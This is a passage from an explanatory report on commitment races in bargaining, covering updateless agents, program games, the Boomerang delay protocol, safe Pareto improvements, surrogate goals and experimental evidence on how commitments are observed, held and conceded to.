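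Soto agrees that an updateless agent can go on learning, but it must decide in advance which of its actions may depend on what it learns. Letting its demand depend on the counterpart's can avoid a clash but invites exploitation, while ignoring the counterpart's demand resists exploitation but risks conflict. Which policy is better depends on the agent's initial beliefs about whom it will meet, so updatelessness alone does not determine the choice.

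The problem is clearest when two updateless agents bargain. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that if both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Suppose each must choose between binding itself to 60 of the 100 units and staying flexible, and each believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has bound itself. As in the earlier analysis of the race, each expects 52 from binding itself and 49 from waiting. Each therefore binds itself to 60, the policy that looked best beforehand, and loses 20 because it was wrong about the other.

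Soto argues that an agent cannot escape this problem by learning everything first and only then deciding which information to use. A counterpart could still influence that decision through what the agent had learned, unless the decision did not depend on that information, in which case the agent would be updateless again.

A commenter suggested a compromise: an agent could respond to what it works out by reasoning but not to what it observes. Such an agent would never have a motive to stop thinking. Soto doubts that every other agent would refrain from exploiting this. If the agent changes its demand when it works out that its counterpart is stubborn, the counterpart still gains by making its stubbornness possible to work out.

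Greater intelligence might not solve the problem either. Soto compares two tasks for a program that plays the board game Go: beating a human, and beating a copy of itself. The first gets easier as the program improves, but the second doesn't, because its opponent improves too. More capable bargainers can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to gain a little more than their share. Soto thinks it is less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences could easily coordinate on efficient outcomes without falling into commitment races. He concedes that practical rules about which information is safe to learn might work very well.

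The agent must also convince its counterpart that it is updateless. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, ordinary decision-making works well in the vast majority of situations, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit of using what it knows. It would also have to work out later which policy had been best beforehand. A counterpart that doubts the agent will do this may demand 80 anyway, expecting the agent to give in.

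Soto is unsure whether updateless agents would thrive in the long run. An agent that always acts aggressively because it expects others to yield is making a large bet on its initial beliefs. It gains a lot where those beliefs are right and ends up in conflict where they are wrong. An agent that responds to what it learns avoids these conflicts, but others may exploit it until it has few resources left.

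### Revising a policy after thinking of something new

An updateless agent may settle on a policy too early. In Macé and colleagues' game of Chicken, for example, Alice resolves never to swerve and only later thinks of the "crazy" type of opponent. If she is "closed-minded", she keeps to her policy anyway. Macé and colleagues propose that she be "open-minded" instead. When she thinks of a new possibility, she should ask what probability she should have assigned it at the outset, and then follow the policy that would have been best given that probability.

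Suppose Alice sees her opponent driving straight at her. She had believed this could not happen, and seeing it makes her think of the crazy type. An ordinary agent would now swerve because the opponent is not going to. Open-minded Alice ignores this fact about her present opponent and estimates how common crazy opponents were to begin with. If her estimate is 30 per cent, she swerves, since the threshold in this game is 10 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, she drives straight on and crashes, because never swerving loses her 0.5 on average, while being ready to swerve would lose her 1.

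This proposal lets her correct an ignorant commitment without giving way to every opponent that acts tough. But a normal opponent might predict that she will swerve once she thinks of the crazy type. It can then drive straight to make her think of that type, and she gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues also describe a variant in which Alice keeps her original policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her in this way. In this game, she would never swerve, however common crazy opponents were. They therefore prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit, and they show that no policy can always be both unexploitable and best ex ante.

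Kokotajlo objected that this brings back the commitment race. Agents could commit to strange or extreme strategies so that others become aware of them, revise their initial beliefs and give way. He granted that it may be harder to change what an agent thinks it should have believed at the start than to change what it believes now, but he wanted to see how much of the problem that difference would solve.

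Defenders of the proposal replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy opponents from the beginning. She would have been ready to swerve then too, and normal opponents would have taken advantage of it. On this view, open-mindedness only gives others a reason to tell her things she would have wanted to know. The reply is convincing if Alice forms a sound estimate of how common each type is. But a counterpart can choose which possibilities to tell her about. It might tell her about opponents that never yield but not about others that would have yielded to her, and she would then yield more often than she should.

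## The case for conditional and provisional commitments

With the partial commitments in DiGiovanni's model, an agent can commit now to how it will decide and leave open how much it will demand. This gives it an alternative to the options considered so far, which were to fix a demand early or late, with or without looking at the counterpart first.

Much then depends on which part the agent fixes first. Procedures, like demands, can conflict, and a counterpart can exploit a procedure that allows concessions too easily.

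### Programs that read each other

Researchers study such procedures formally using program games. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action for that player's side. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's. They get 2 each if both programs cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, its player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and otherwise defects, both cooperate and get 2. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the programs no longer match and the other one defects too. Neither player gains by switching, and neither risks exploitation. They must submit exactly the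 same text, but neither cares which text, so a published standard would be enough to coordinate them.

In a dispute over shares, the players do care, because each prefers a program that favours its own side. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting to show how the attempt can fail. The first assistant's principal values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, while the second's values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0.

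Suppose the first principal thinks the other side may submit a flexible program, which chooses slot 2 unless it reads a program that always chooses slot 1, in which case it also chooses slot 1. Always choosing slot 1 earns 3 against this program but nothing against one that always chooses slot 2. Always choosing slot 2 earns 1 against either. Always choosing slot 1 is therefore better if the chance of facing a flexible program is above one in three. If both principals reason this way, each submits a program that always chooses its own preferred slot, and they never meet. This happens even though each program can read the other perfectly, because the principals had already chosen programs that ignore what they read.

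### Binding early to a constraint

The simplest partial commitment is a minimum, such as a promise never to accept less than half. It leaves the agent free to decide later how much more to ask for. But a modest minimum can be a worse gamble than a bold demand if the agent's aim is to win a larger share.

Suppose a share p of counterparts has already committed to 60, and the rest are responsive and claim everything above the agent's minimum. An agent with a minimum of 45 loses 20 against the committed counterparts and gets 45 from the others, for an average of 45 − 65p. That is better than the 40 it would get by waiting only if p is below 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. An early demand for 60 was better than waiting whenever p was below 25 per cent. The minimum of 45 causes the same conflicts as the demand for 60, but against a responsive counterpart it gains only 5 units over waiting, compared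 with 20 for the demand. A minimum of 40 avoids those conflicts, and its main use is to limit the penalty for looking.

An agent can instead constrain how it will reason. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the counterpart's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the two disagree. This program could settle on an even split with a copy of itself, but it fights a counterpart committed to demanding 60 out of 100 because it won't accept less than 50.

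Looser constraints avoid this problem. If the agent hands its remaining decisions to a successor, for example, the successor can work out a demand once it knows more. But a responsive counterpart can concede only to a demand it can see. If the successor names its demand after the counterpart has committed, the agent loses the same influence it would have lost by waiting. A loose constraint is most valuable when it rules out conduct the agent would regret, such as making an irrevocable demand before considering what a counterpart might think fair.

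### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang lets agents commit quickly but gives them time to reconsider. They publish their commitments on shared infrastructure, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each one arrived. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and the agent decides before then whether to confirm or withdraw it.

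Suppose the period is one minute. Alice publishes a demand for 60 of the 100 units, and a second later Bob, who has not yet seen hers, also demands 60. If their commitments were irrevocable from the start, they would already be in conflict. Under the protocol, they have most of a minute to notice the clash. Bob can withdraw his demand if Alice confirms hers, and then take the remaining 40. This works only if the period is longer than the verification lag.

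On its own, the delay would only create a new race to confirm first, since a confirmed demand pressures the other agent to withdraw. The protocol therefore does not let anyone shorten the period, and it keeps decisions secret until the period ends. Each agent files its decision in scrambled form (a cryptographic hash) and reveals it later, when anyone can check it against the hash. Anyone who learns a decision early gains the power to cancel the commitment, so Alice would be unwise to show Bob that she has confirmed. Only the agent that published later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's.

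The timing of a secret decision can signal what was decided. An agent that files as soon as it has published has probably decided not to withdraw, so agents might race to file. The proposed remedy is to accept no decisions until part of the period has passed.

These rules give Bob a good reason to make his decision conditional on Alice's. If Alice confirms, he gets 40 instead of losing 20, and if she withdraws, he can still get 60. He might confirm regardless in the hope that Alice will expect this and withdraw, but he cannot show her that he has done so. Alice's payoffs are the same as in the earlier choice between demanding 60 at once and waiting, so she should confirm unless the chance that Bob confirms regardless is above 25 per cent.

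The protocol makes losing the race to publish first less dangerous, though the winner still gets the larger share. A further rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. In a game of Chicken, suppose Alice has published first and Bob expects to swerve, which would give her 10 and him −20. Bob proposes that both stop, and that he pay her 1 and publicly call her the braver driver. He lets Alice make her withdrawal conditional on his carrying out this offer, which would give her 11 and him −1. Alice can also refuse and hold out for a better offer, but if she waits too long there may be no time for another.

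Boomerang is a proposal, and it leaves some problems open. The hardest is getting everyone to use the protocol. An agent that can bind itself irrevocably elsewhere has a strong reason to do so, particularly against counterparts that can still withdraw. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable proxy to file it. Nobody else would hold the secret needed to cancel the commitment, but the counterpart might still believe the announcement.

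### Keeping the demand and changing the conflict

Agents can also keep their demands and agree on a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents, A and B, negotiating over the values of a successor AI. A would demand a 50 per cent share whatever happened. B would demand 80 per cent and set off a doomsday device if A refused. These demands are incompatible, so B would set off the device.

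Suppose each agent submits a renegotiation program. If the other side has not submitted one, the program does what the agent originally planned. If both have, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. These demands are incompatible, so each program proposes that both agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, this contest replaces the use of the device. Neither side has lowered its demand, and both prefer the contest to destruction.

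A takeover attempt is still a conflict, and the two sides could agree to settle it by milder means. They might simulate a war and honour the result, or divide the chances of winning a disputed territory by a lottery that matches each side's odds in a real war. Single combat between champions is a partial historical precedent.

All of these are safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, where they studied players who hand a game over to representatives. The players can see that the change helps them without predicting what their representatives will do or agreeing on a fair division.

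Renegotiation does not invite high demands in the way that backing down does. Suppose an agent and its counterpart both demand 60 of the 100 units, and their programs renegotiate to 40 each and waste the remaining 20. If the agent had backed down, the counterpart would have got 60. With renegotiation it gets 40, the same as if it had accepted the agent's demand, so it gains nothing by holding out. A well-designed program would also refuse to renegotiate with a counterpart that had raised its demand because renegotiation was available.

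That last condition matters because a fallback that encourages higher demands can leave both sides worse off than having no fallback. In the earlier race, each side either binds itself to 60 or waits, and each binds itself with probability 1/7. Without a fallback, each expects about 48.6 units. If they keep the same probabilities and replace conflict with 40 each, they expect about 49.8. But if they choose again knowing about the fallback, binding is no worse than waiting against a bound counterpart, since the agent gets 40 either way, and it still wins 60 from one that waits. Both therefore bind themselves, and each ends up with 40.

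### What the 2024 result guarantees

An arrangement that benefits everyone can still fail if no one has a reason to adopt it alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would choose renegotiation on their own. Each agent in their model submits a program without seeing the other's. It chooses the program it expects to do best, based on beliefs that may be wrong.

The first result is that an agent never expects to lose by adding a renegotiation clause to its program, provided the agent is certain that nobody will punish it for the clause. If the counterpart agrees to the same fallback, both do at least as well as they would have without the clause. Otherwise, the program behaves as if the clause were not there.

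The agents may still disagree about the fallback. One might accept only a lottery based on each side's chance of winning a war, and the other only an even lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The agents have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can achieve the same results under any rule by adjusting their sets.

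When two demands of 60 clash, an agent can safely include in its set any outcome that gives the counterpart 40, the least the counterpart could get in any efficient division. This offer does not reward a counterpart for bargaining harder, since it could have had 40 by conceding. If both agents make such offers, their sets overlap at 40 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that when both agents extend their sets in this way, neither gets less than it would in its worst efficient outcome. They call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum.

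The guarantee is only as good as that worst outcome. If neither agent can demand more than 60 of the 100 units, the guarantee turns a loss of 20 into a gain of 40. If they can demand all 100, the worst efficient outcome for an agent is getting nothing, so the guarantee is zero. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two nations that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war in which each loses 50. The guarantee replaces the loss of 50 with zero.

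In the earlier race with demands for everything, conflict occurred about 51 per cent of the time and each side expected 14.3 units. If each conflict instead gave both sides zero and demands stayed the same, each side would expect about 24.5 units, but just over half of the surplus would still be wasted. The result protects against outcomes worse than total surrender, but much less against ordinary failures to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee follows from their assumptions. An agent has a reason to hold out for a very favourable fallback if it expects its counterpart to accept it.

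### What the result assumes

The proof shows only that agents do no worse by renegotiating. The conclusion that they will renegotiate also depends on assuming that they choose to do so when they expect the same payoff either way.

The assumption about punishment needs more defence. If the agent offers a fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder because of it, a counterpart that does so loses the fallback, which defeats the purpose of bargaining harder. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a counterpart might respond to a crude sign, such as whether the agent renegotiates at all, rather than study the agent's program in detail. A counterpart that refuses to renegotiate could then treat the agent's willingness to do so as weakness.

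A small risk of this kind could cancel the benefit. In the race with demands of 60, the fallback saves the agent 60 units in about 2 per cent of encounters, or 1.2 units on average. If a counterpart that would have accepted the agent's demand holds out because it sees that the agent is willing to renegotiate, and then refuses the fallback, the agent loses 20 instead of gaining 60. If this happens in more than about 1.5 per cent of encounters, the agent does better without the clause. The agent can tolerate more such counterparts where conflict would otherwise be common, because the fallback then saves more.

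The proof also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently. This assumption fits poorly with a theory of when to commit, since an agent that commits first usually hopes to influence the other's choice. The Center reports that in unpublished work the core argument did not seem to need the assumption, but it has not yet checked this precisely.

Verification is also difficult, because each agent must be able to confirm both what the other's program does and what it would have done against a different program. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the counterpart demanded 60 all along or raised its demand in response to the fallback. The Center has also found a weakness in the published algorithm, which offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same type of program, even one that renegotiates more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the Center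 has not yet formally confirmed that it does.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

People and institutions can seldom read each other's decision procedures, but they can often see whether someone kept a promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for safe Pareto improvements that need only this kind of checking. Courts or the threat of a damaged reputation can enforce such promises.

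One kind of commitment is a promise not to take certain actions. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob and can hide loopholes in the small print. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If Alice credibly promises to add no loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, each side then gains one unit whether their demands are high, medium or low. The promise doesn't settle how much each will demand, but it improves every result, including a failure to agree.

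Another kind replaces the dispute with a "token game". For example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Instead of acting, they write their choices on paper, reveal them at the same time, and carry out the result they agreed in advance for that pair of choices. Some of these results are lotteries, so the payoffs below are averages, with the first country's given first.

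| Choices | Original dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The token game turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, which keeps each country's incentives in the same proportions. The countries should therefore make the same choices as before and do at least as well. If both choose the navy, a coin toss decides between joint control and war, so they fight half as often.

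This method cannot help with the division of 100 units. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no two-player token game of this type works if two or more of the original outcomes are efficient. The divisions 60–40 and 40–60 are both efficient, so the token game has to leave payoffs of 40 and 60 unchanged. The only formula of the form mv + b that does so leaves every payoff unchanged, including the loss of 20 in a conflict.

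The agents can do more if both can prove what they would have done in the original game. They can then agree that if both would have demanded 60, each will get 40 instead, and that every other outcome will stay the same. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an improvement of this kind exists whenever the original game could end inefficiently. But it is much harder to prove what one would have done than what one did. Someone who had publicly planned to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper might be able to, for example. Bargainers who can check only each other's actions may be unable to use this kind of improvement, which is the most useful kind in a dispute over shares.

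### When to adopt these arrangements

A crude early commitment can rule out renegotiation, however much both sides would gain from it. This happens if an agent binds itself to answer every refusal with conflict and to ignore any proposal for a milder alternative.

A sensible precaution can have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a change that could limit further damage. The developers could have added a narrow exception that allows such a change when the AI cannot consult anyone.

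The Center has in mind a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor to draw threats away from what the agent originally cared about. Suppose Bob demands a payment from Alice and threatens to destroy 20 units of her property if she refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost him 5. Alice creates a successor that also cares about a worthless token and would be as likely to pay to protect the token as to protect the property. If destroying the token would cost Bob only 4, he does better to threaten the token, since his chance of being paid is the same. If the successor then refuses, Alice's property survives.

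The Center suggests, with some hesitation, that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If the successor adopts the surrogate goal first, it already cares about the token when it decides how to respond to threats, so it has no reason to become bolder. If Alice decides first, she may resolve to refuse every demand because she knows that only a worthless token will be harmed. Bob would then have no reason to threaten the token and might go back to threatening her property.

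How strict this ordering must be depends on what counterparts require. They might ask only that the agent's demand not depend on whether they take part in the arrangement. An agent that demands 60 per cent in either case passes this test, even if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that the counterpart would not take part. A stricter test would exclude such an agent, because its hope of a milder conflict had already raised its demand. The Center has not settled which test is needed. Under the stricter one, the case for adopting a surrogate goal early is stronger, since an agent that expects to adopt one later may already be making bolder decisions because of that expectation.

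Waiting can therefore either preserve or eliminate safe Pareto improvements. They may also be harder to arrange once one side has committed, so an agent that commits second could lose the opportunity. The Center worries that efforts to stop AI systems from committing rashly might also delay commitments that would make conflict less destructive.

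## Whether commitments are seen, hold and make others give way

Renegotiation and conditional programs work only if each agent can verify what the other has committed to. The arguments for committing first, waiting and refusing to look depend on similar facts. A commitment helps the agent that makes it if the counterpart sees it in time, expects it to hold and would rather concede than fight. Theory shows how much each condition matters, and experiments with people suggest roughly how often the conditions are met.

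### Whether the counterpart sees the commitment

An agent gains most from committing first if its counterpart can reliably see the commitment. If counterparts often miss or misread commitments, an agent that waits gives up little influence. Conditional commitments need even better observation, because the programs that make them have to read each other. If an agent instead refuses to look at its counterpart's demand, the counterpart has to confirm that the agent has not learned it, which is harder than seeing a commitment.

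Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the second assumption and found that even slight noise in what the other player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a small game like the one below. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

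| | Follower concedes | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is firm** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is mild** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If neither player sees the other's choice, the leader does better by being mild, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader can be firm. The follower then concedes, because it gets 2.40 by conceding and only 0.80 by resisting, and the leader gets 4.80.

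Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If both players expect the leader to be firm, the follower will dismiss any report of mildness as an error and concede anyway. The leader would then get 6.40 by being mild and 4.80 by being firm, so it would not be firm as expected. If each player makes one definite choice, the leader is mild and the follower resists in the only equilibrium, which is the same outcome as when the follower sees nothing.

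Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome the leader prefers. In that equilibrium of the game above, with 1 per cent errors, the leader is firm 99 per cent of the time. The follower always concedes after a report of firmness and about half the time after a report of mildness.

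The leader is mild 1 per cent of the time and the report is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so a report that the leader is mild is as likely to be false as true. This is why the follower is willing to randomise. In this equilibrium, the leader averages about 4.78 marks with 1 per cent errors and 4.60 with 10 per cent errors, so it keeps almost all of its advantage.

A small cost of observing the leader's action can destroy the value of commitment, as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it could not observe it. A follower that is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, and the leader can exploit that. The value of commitment returns if the players are not perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation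 Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves this value in contests where the second player can pay for a more precise signal.

Theory thus allows both answers, so Huck and Müller ran an experiment. Forty students played each of three versions of the game, in which the follower received a false report 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the time. They played five rounds, each with a new partner. Another 22 people played ten rounds with the 10 per cent error rate. In the versions with errors, the leader drew a numbered chip from an urn to determine whether the follower would receive a true report.

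In the first round, 15 of 20 leaders were firm with no errors, 13 with 1 per cent errors, and 7 with 10 per cent errors. By the fifth round, 14, 19 and 14 were firm, respectively. In the longer session, 9 of 11 leaders were firm in each of the last three rounds. Bagwell's prediction therefore had some success with inexperienced players who faced noticeable noise, but failed once they had practised.

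The main reason was that followers believed the reports they saw. They conceded after 196 of the 212 reports that the leader had been firm. Leaders noticed this and committed more often. The experiment is a weaker test of whether practised followers randomised as van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium requires, because only 5 of 31 followers received a report of mildness in the final rounds of the 1 per cent session and the longer 10 per cent session.

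### Missed, mistaken and forged commitments

Bagwell's argument applies less strongly to the division of 100 units. In his model, the leader is tempted to be less aggressive once the follower has conceded. An agent whose counterpart has settled for 40 has no such temptation, because it can do no better than demand 60. A split of 60 for the agent and 40 for the counterpart therefore remains an equilibrium when the counterpart sees the agent's demand imperfectly, but so does the reverse. A counterpart that is certain the agent will demand only 40 can dismiss a report of a higher demand and demand 60 itself.

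Slight noise makes a commitment useless only against a counterpart that had already almost ruled the commitment out. Suppose the counterpart thinks the agent has bound itself to either 60 or 40, and it reads a report of 60. If it concedes, it gets 40. If it demands 60, it gets 60 when the agent is bound to 40 and loses 20 when the agent is bound to 60. It should therefore concede if it puts the chance that the agent is bound to 60 above 25 per cent. If reports are wrong 1 per cent of the time, a report of 60 raises that chance above 25 per cent unless the counterpart previously put it below about 1 in 300. If reports are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threshold is 1 in 28.

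A bigger danger is that the counterpart misses the commitment. Suppose one counterpart in ten has already bound itself to 60, and the others would give way to a commitment they saw but claim 60 if they missed it. If the agent would get only 40 by waiting, binding itself to 60 is worthwhile as long as the others miss the commitment less than about 17 per cent of the time. If the others would split evenly with an agent that waited, the limit falls to about 4 per cent. An agent that commits first therefore needs a fairly reliable channel, and the better the terms it could get by waiting, the more reliable the channel must be.

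The errors in the experiment came from an urn, and neither player could influence them. In bargaining, however, an agent that has not bound itself has a motive to look as if it has. It could then demand 60 and still retreat to 40 if the counterpart resisted. By the same calculation as before, the counterpart should give way if it thinks that more than a quarter of such claims are genuine, so bluffing can work even when most claims are false. But as bluffs become more common, an honest agent needs better proof to distinguish itself from the bluffers.

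To settle the matter for AI systems, researchers would need to measure how often a counterpart recognises a real commitment made with a particular device, how often a false one deceives it, and how long confirmation takes. They would also need to know whether the counterpart treats a commitment it has observed as binding. Language models differed on this last point in the repeated games that Shi and colleagues studied.

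### Whether the commitment holds

An irreversible commitment puts the most pressure on a counterpart that can concede, but it also does the most harm if the counterpart cannot. If the agent can retreat with little loss, it has less reason to wait, because an early mistake does little harm. But it also gains less by committing early, because its counterpart may expect it to retreat.

Crawford studied bargainers who do not know in advance how large a penalty they will face for retreating. Muthoo (1996) assumed that both sides know these penalties from the start, and that they rise with the amount conceded. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes Muthoo's model as one in which two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, the Nash bargaining solution picks a compromise, taking into account each player's penalty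 for accepting less than it demanded. The model has one efficient outcome, in which a player's share increases with its own penalty for retreating.

Suppose the agent incurs a penalty of k₁ units for each unit it concedes, and the counterpart a penalty of k₂ units. If both care only about the units they end up with, they divide the surplus in the ratio 1 + k₁ to 1 + k₂ in Muthoo's model. For example, if the agent's penalty is 2 and the counterpart's is 1, they divide 100 units 60 to 40. Neither incurs a penalty, because their demands are compatible. Known penalties for conceding thus affect the division without causing conflict.

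Dutta's own version replaced the compromise with a second stage in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing. As in his later model, the more one side demands, the less the other has to lose by refusing.

Suppose each side faces a penalty of 2 units for every unit it concedes, and consider a division of 70 for the agent and 30 for the counterpart. The counterpart could raise its demand to 50. If the agent conceded the extra 20 units, it would have 50 minus a penalty of 40, and the remaining 10 is better than nothing. If the counterpart conceded instead, it would get 30 minus a penalty of 40, so it would rather hold out. The agent therefore gives way, and the counterpart gets 50 instead of 30. The agent's large share was unsafe because it could cover the penalty for conceding, while the counterpart's share could not.

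At a division of 60 to 40, the counterpart can no longer make this challenge, because it would be willing to back down itself if it demanded less than 60, and the agent would be unwilling to back down if it demanded more. The table shows which divisions are safe from such challenges when both sides face the same penalty.

| Penalty for each unit conceded | Share of the 100 units that either side can get |
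|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 to 75 |
| 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 2 | 40 to 60 |
| 10 | 48 to 52 |

The range narrows as the penalties for retreating grow. Dutta's later model allows many rounds of bargaining, and it gives the same range for equally patient bargainers who would renegotiate any wasteful plan. As the penalties grow without limit, only one division remains. With equal patience and equal penalties, it is an even split. If the agent's penalty is always twice the counterpart's, the agent gets two-thirds. A more patient bargainer also gets more.

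When the two sides value the surplus differently, this limit matches Kalai's 1977 bargaining solution, which fixes the ratio between their gains and is different from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two players divide 100 chips, which one can cash for $3 each and the other for $1 each. With equal patience and equal costs of retreat, Kalai's solution gives the first player 25 chips and the second 75, so each receives $75. The Nash solution gives each player 50 chips.

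The limit does not carry over to commitments that nobody can revoke. If neither side can concede, any efficient division can be an equilibrium, and so can permanent disagreement. A tiny possibility of retreat is enough to rule out most of these outcomes, even though nobody retreats. A designer who makes a commitment device impossible to revoke may therefore leave open many outcomes that allowing retreat at a very heavy penalty would have ruled out.

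But these reassuring results hold only if each side knows how much the other would lose by backing down. If those losses are uncertain, as in Crawford's model, the same tactics can end in conflict.

### What a way out costs and saves

Suppose an agent in the division of 100 units commits to demanding 60 but can withdraw by giving up 20. If it meets a counterpart also committed to 60, it withdraws, takes the remaining 40 and ends up with 20 instead of losing 20. If one counterpart in ten has committed and all the others give way, the agent expects 56, compared with 52 from an irrevocable demand for 60.

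However, a counterpart that knows the agent would rather withdraw than fight has a reason to hold out. If more than one in nine of the responsive counterparts hold out, the irrevocable demand becomes the better choice. If more than about 44 per cent do, the agent would do better to wait, even if waiting yielded only 40. A higher cost of withdrawal makes the commitment more forceful but increases the loss from a mistake. At a cost of 60 or more, the agent gains nothing by withdrawing, so its commitment is in effect irrevocable.

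People can break most of their commitments if they accept a penalty. Dutta lists several such penalties. Voters may punish a leader who backs down from a public demand, and Tomz (2007) found direct evidence of these audience costs in experiments embedded in opinion surveys. A union can dismiss a negotiator who concedes too much, and a person who gives way may lose face.

The penalty for backing down can also disappear when the terms of the discussion change. Between 1985 and 1988, Canada and the United States negotiated over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada's government had publicly claimed sovereignty over these waters, and Canadians saw the dispute as a challenge to that sovereignty, which left their negotiators little room for compromise. In a later round, the negotiators sidestepped the question of sovereignty. Dutta describes this as in effect a retreat from the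 earlier demand that did not meet the same resistance at home. A counterpart might reasonably expect such a commitment not to outlast the current round of talks.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) that let people choose how firmly to commit. The person receiving an offer first announced the smallest amount they would accept and set a cost they would pay for accepting less. Many could have committed more firmly but set the cost so low that they would still have gained by backing down. The other side conceded more to those whose commitments were fully credible, which fits the theory that firmer commitments win larger concessions.

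For an AI system, the evidence that matters is about who can cancel the commitment and what they would lose by doing so. Tests in which a counterpart offers to pay the developer to release the system from its commitment would be more informative than tests of the system's code alone.

### Whether counterparts give way

An agent that commits first relies on its counterparts to concede to firm demands. If they do, it gains by committing early, and others will be tempted to do the same. If many counterparts refuse unequal terms, the agent does better to wait, commit only to a modest demand, or arrange for conflict to be less destructive.

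Chlaß and Miettinen examined this with 288 students in Jena. In each of 16 rounds, a proposer and a responder who had not met before could divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing, so agreement gave the pair 10 euros more.

One group played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer makes a single offer and the responder can only accept or reject it. A proposer facing a purely self-interested responder should keep everything. In a second group, the responder could first commit irrevocably to rejecting anything below a chosen amount, which the proposer saw before making an offer. The responder should then demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with 2. In a third group, both players could commit at the same time.

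Nobody in the second or third group committed to 10 euros. The commitments clustered around 6 euros, an even split. Proposers in the ultimatum game had almost the same incentives as responders who could commit, but they were much more aggressive and became more so with practice.

Responders still gained a lot from being able to commit. By the last round, they earned an estimated 5.9 euros when only they could commit and 6.0 when both sides could, compared with 3.6 in the ultimatum game. Proposers earned about 6 euros in all three groups, and commitment did not significantly change their earnings. Responders gained largely because fewer bargains failed. By the end, the two sides were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to agree than in the ultimatum game.

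The third group is especially relevant to commitment races, because both sides committed without seeing what the other had done. Proposers had nothing to gain by committing, as in Miettinen and Perea's model, but they did so anyway, usually to an even split. By the end, almost everyone on both sides was committing to 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible commitments had nearly disappeared.

Chlaß and Miettinen do not think a simple dislike of unequal payoffs can explain all this, because that dislike would also have restrained proposers in the ultimatum game. They suggest that people also respond to how much freedom each side leaves the other. A responder who commits to half protects itself from a greedy offer but still leaves the proposer a fair outcome to choose, and the proposer rewards this restraint. Whatever the explanation, the two sides avoided conflict because they shared an obvious standard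 and had 16 rounds to learn that others used it too.

In another early experiment, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side in an ultimatum game bargain through a delegate. When the other side could see the delegate's incentives, delegating helped the side that did it, whether that side made or received the offer. But only one side at a time had a delegate, so the experiment did not test what happens when commitments clash.

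### Choosing to move first

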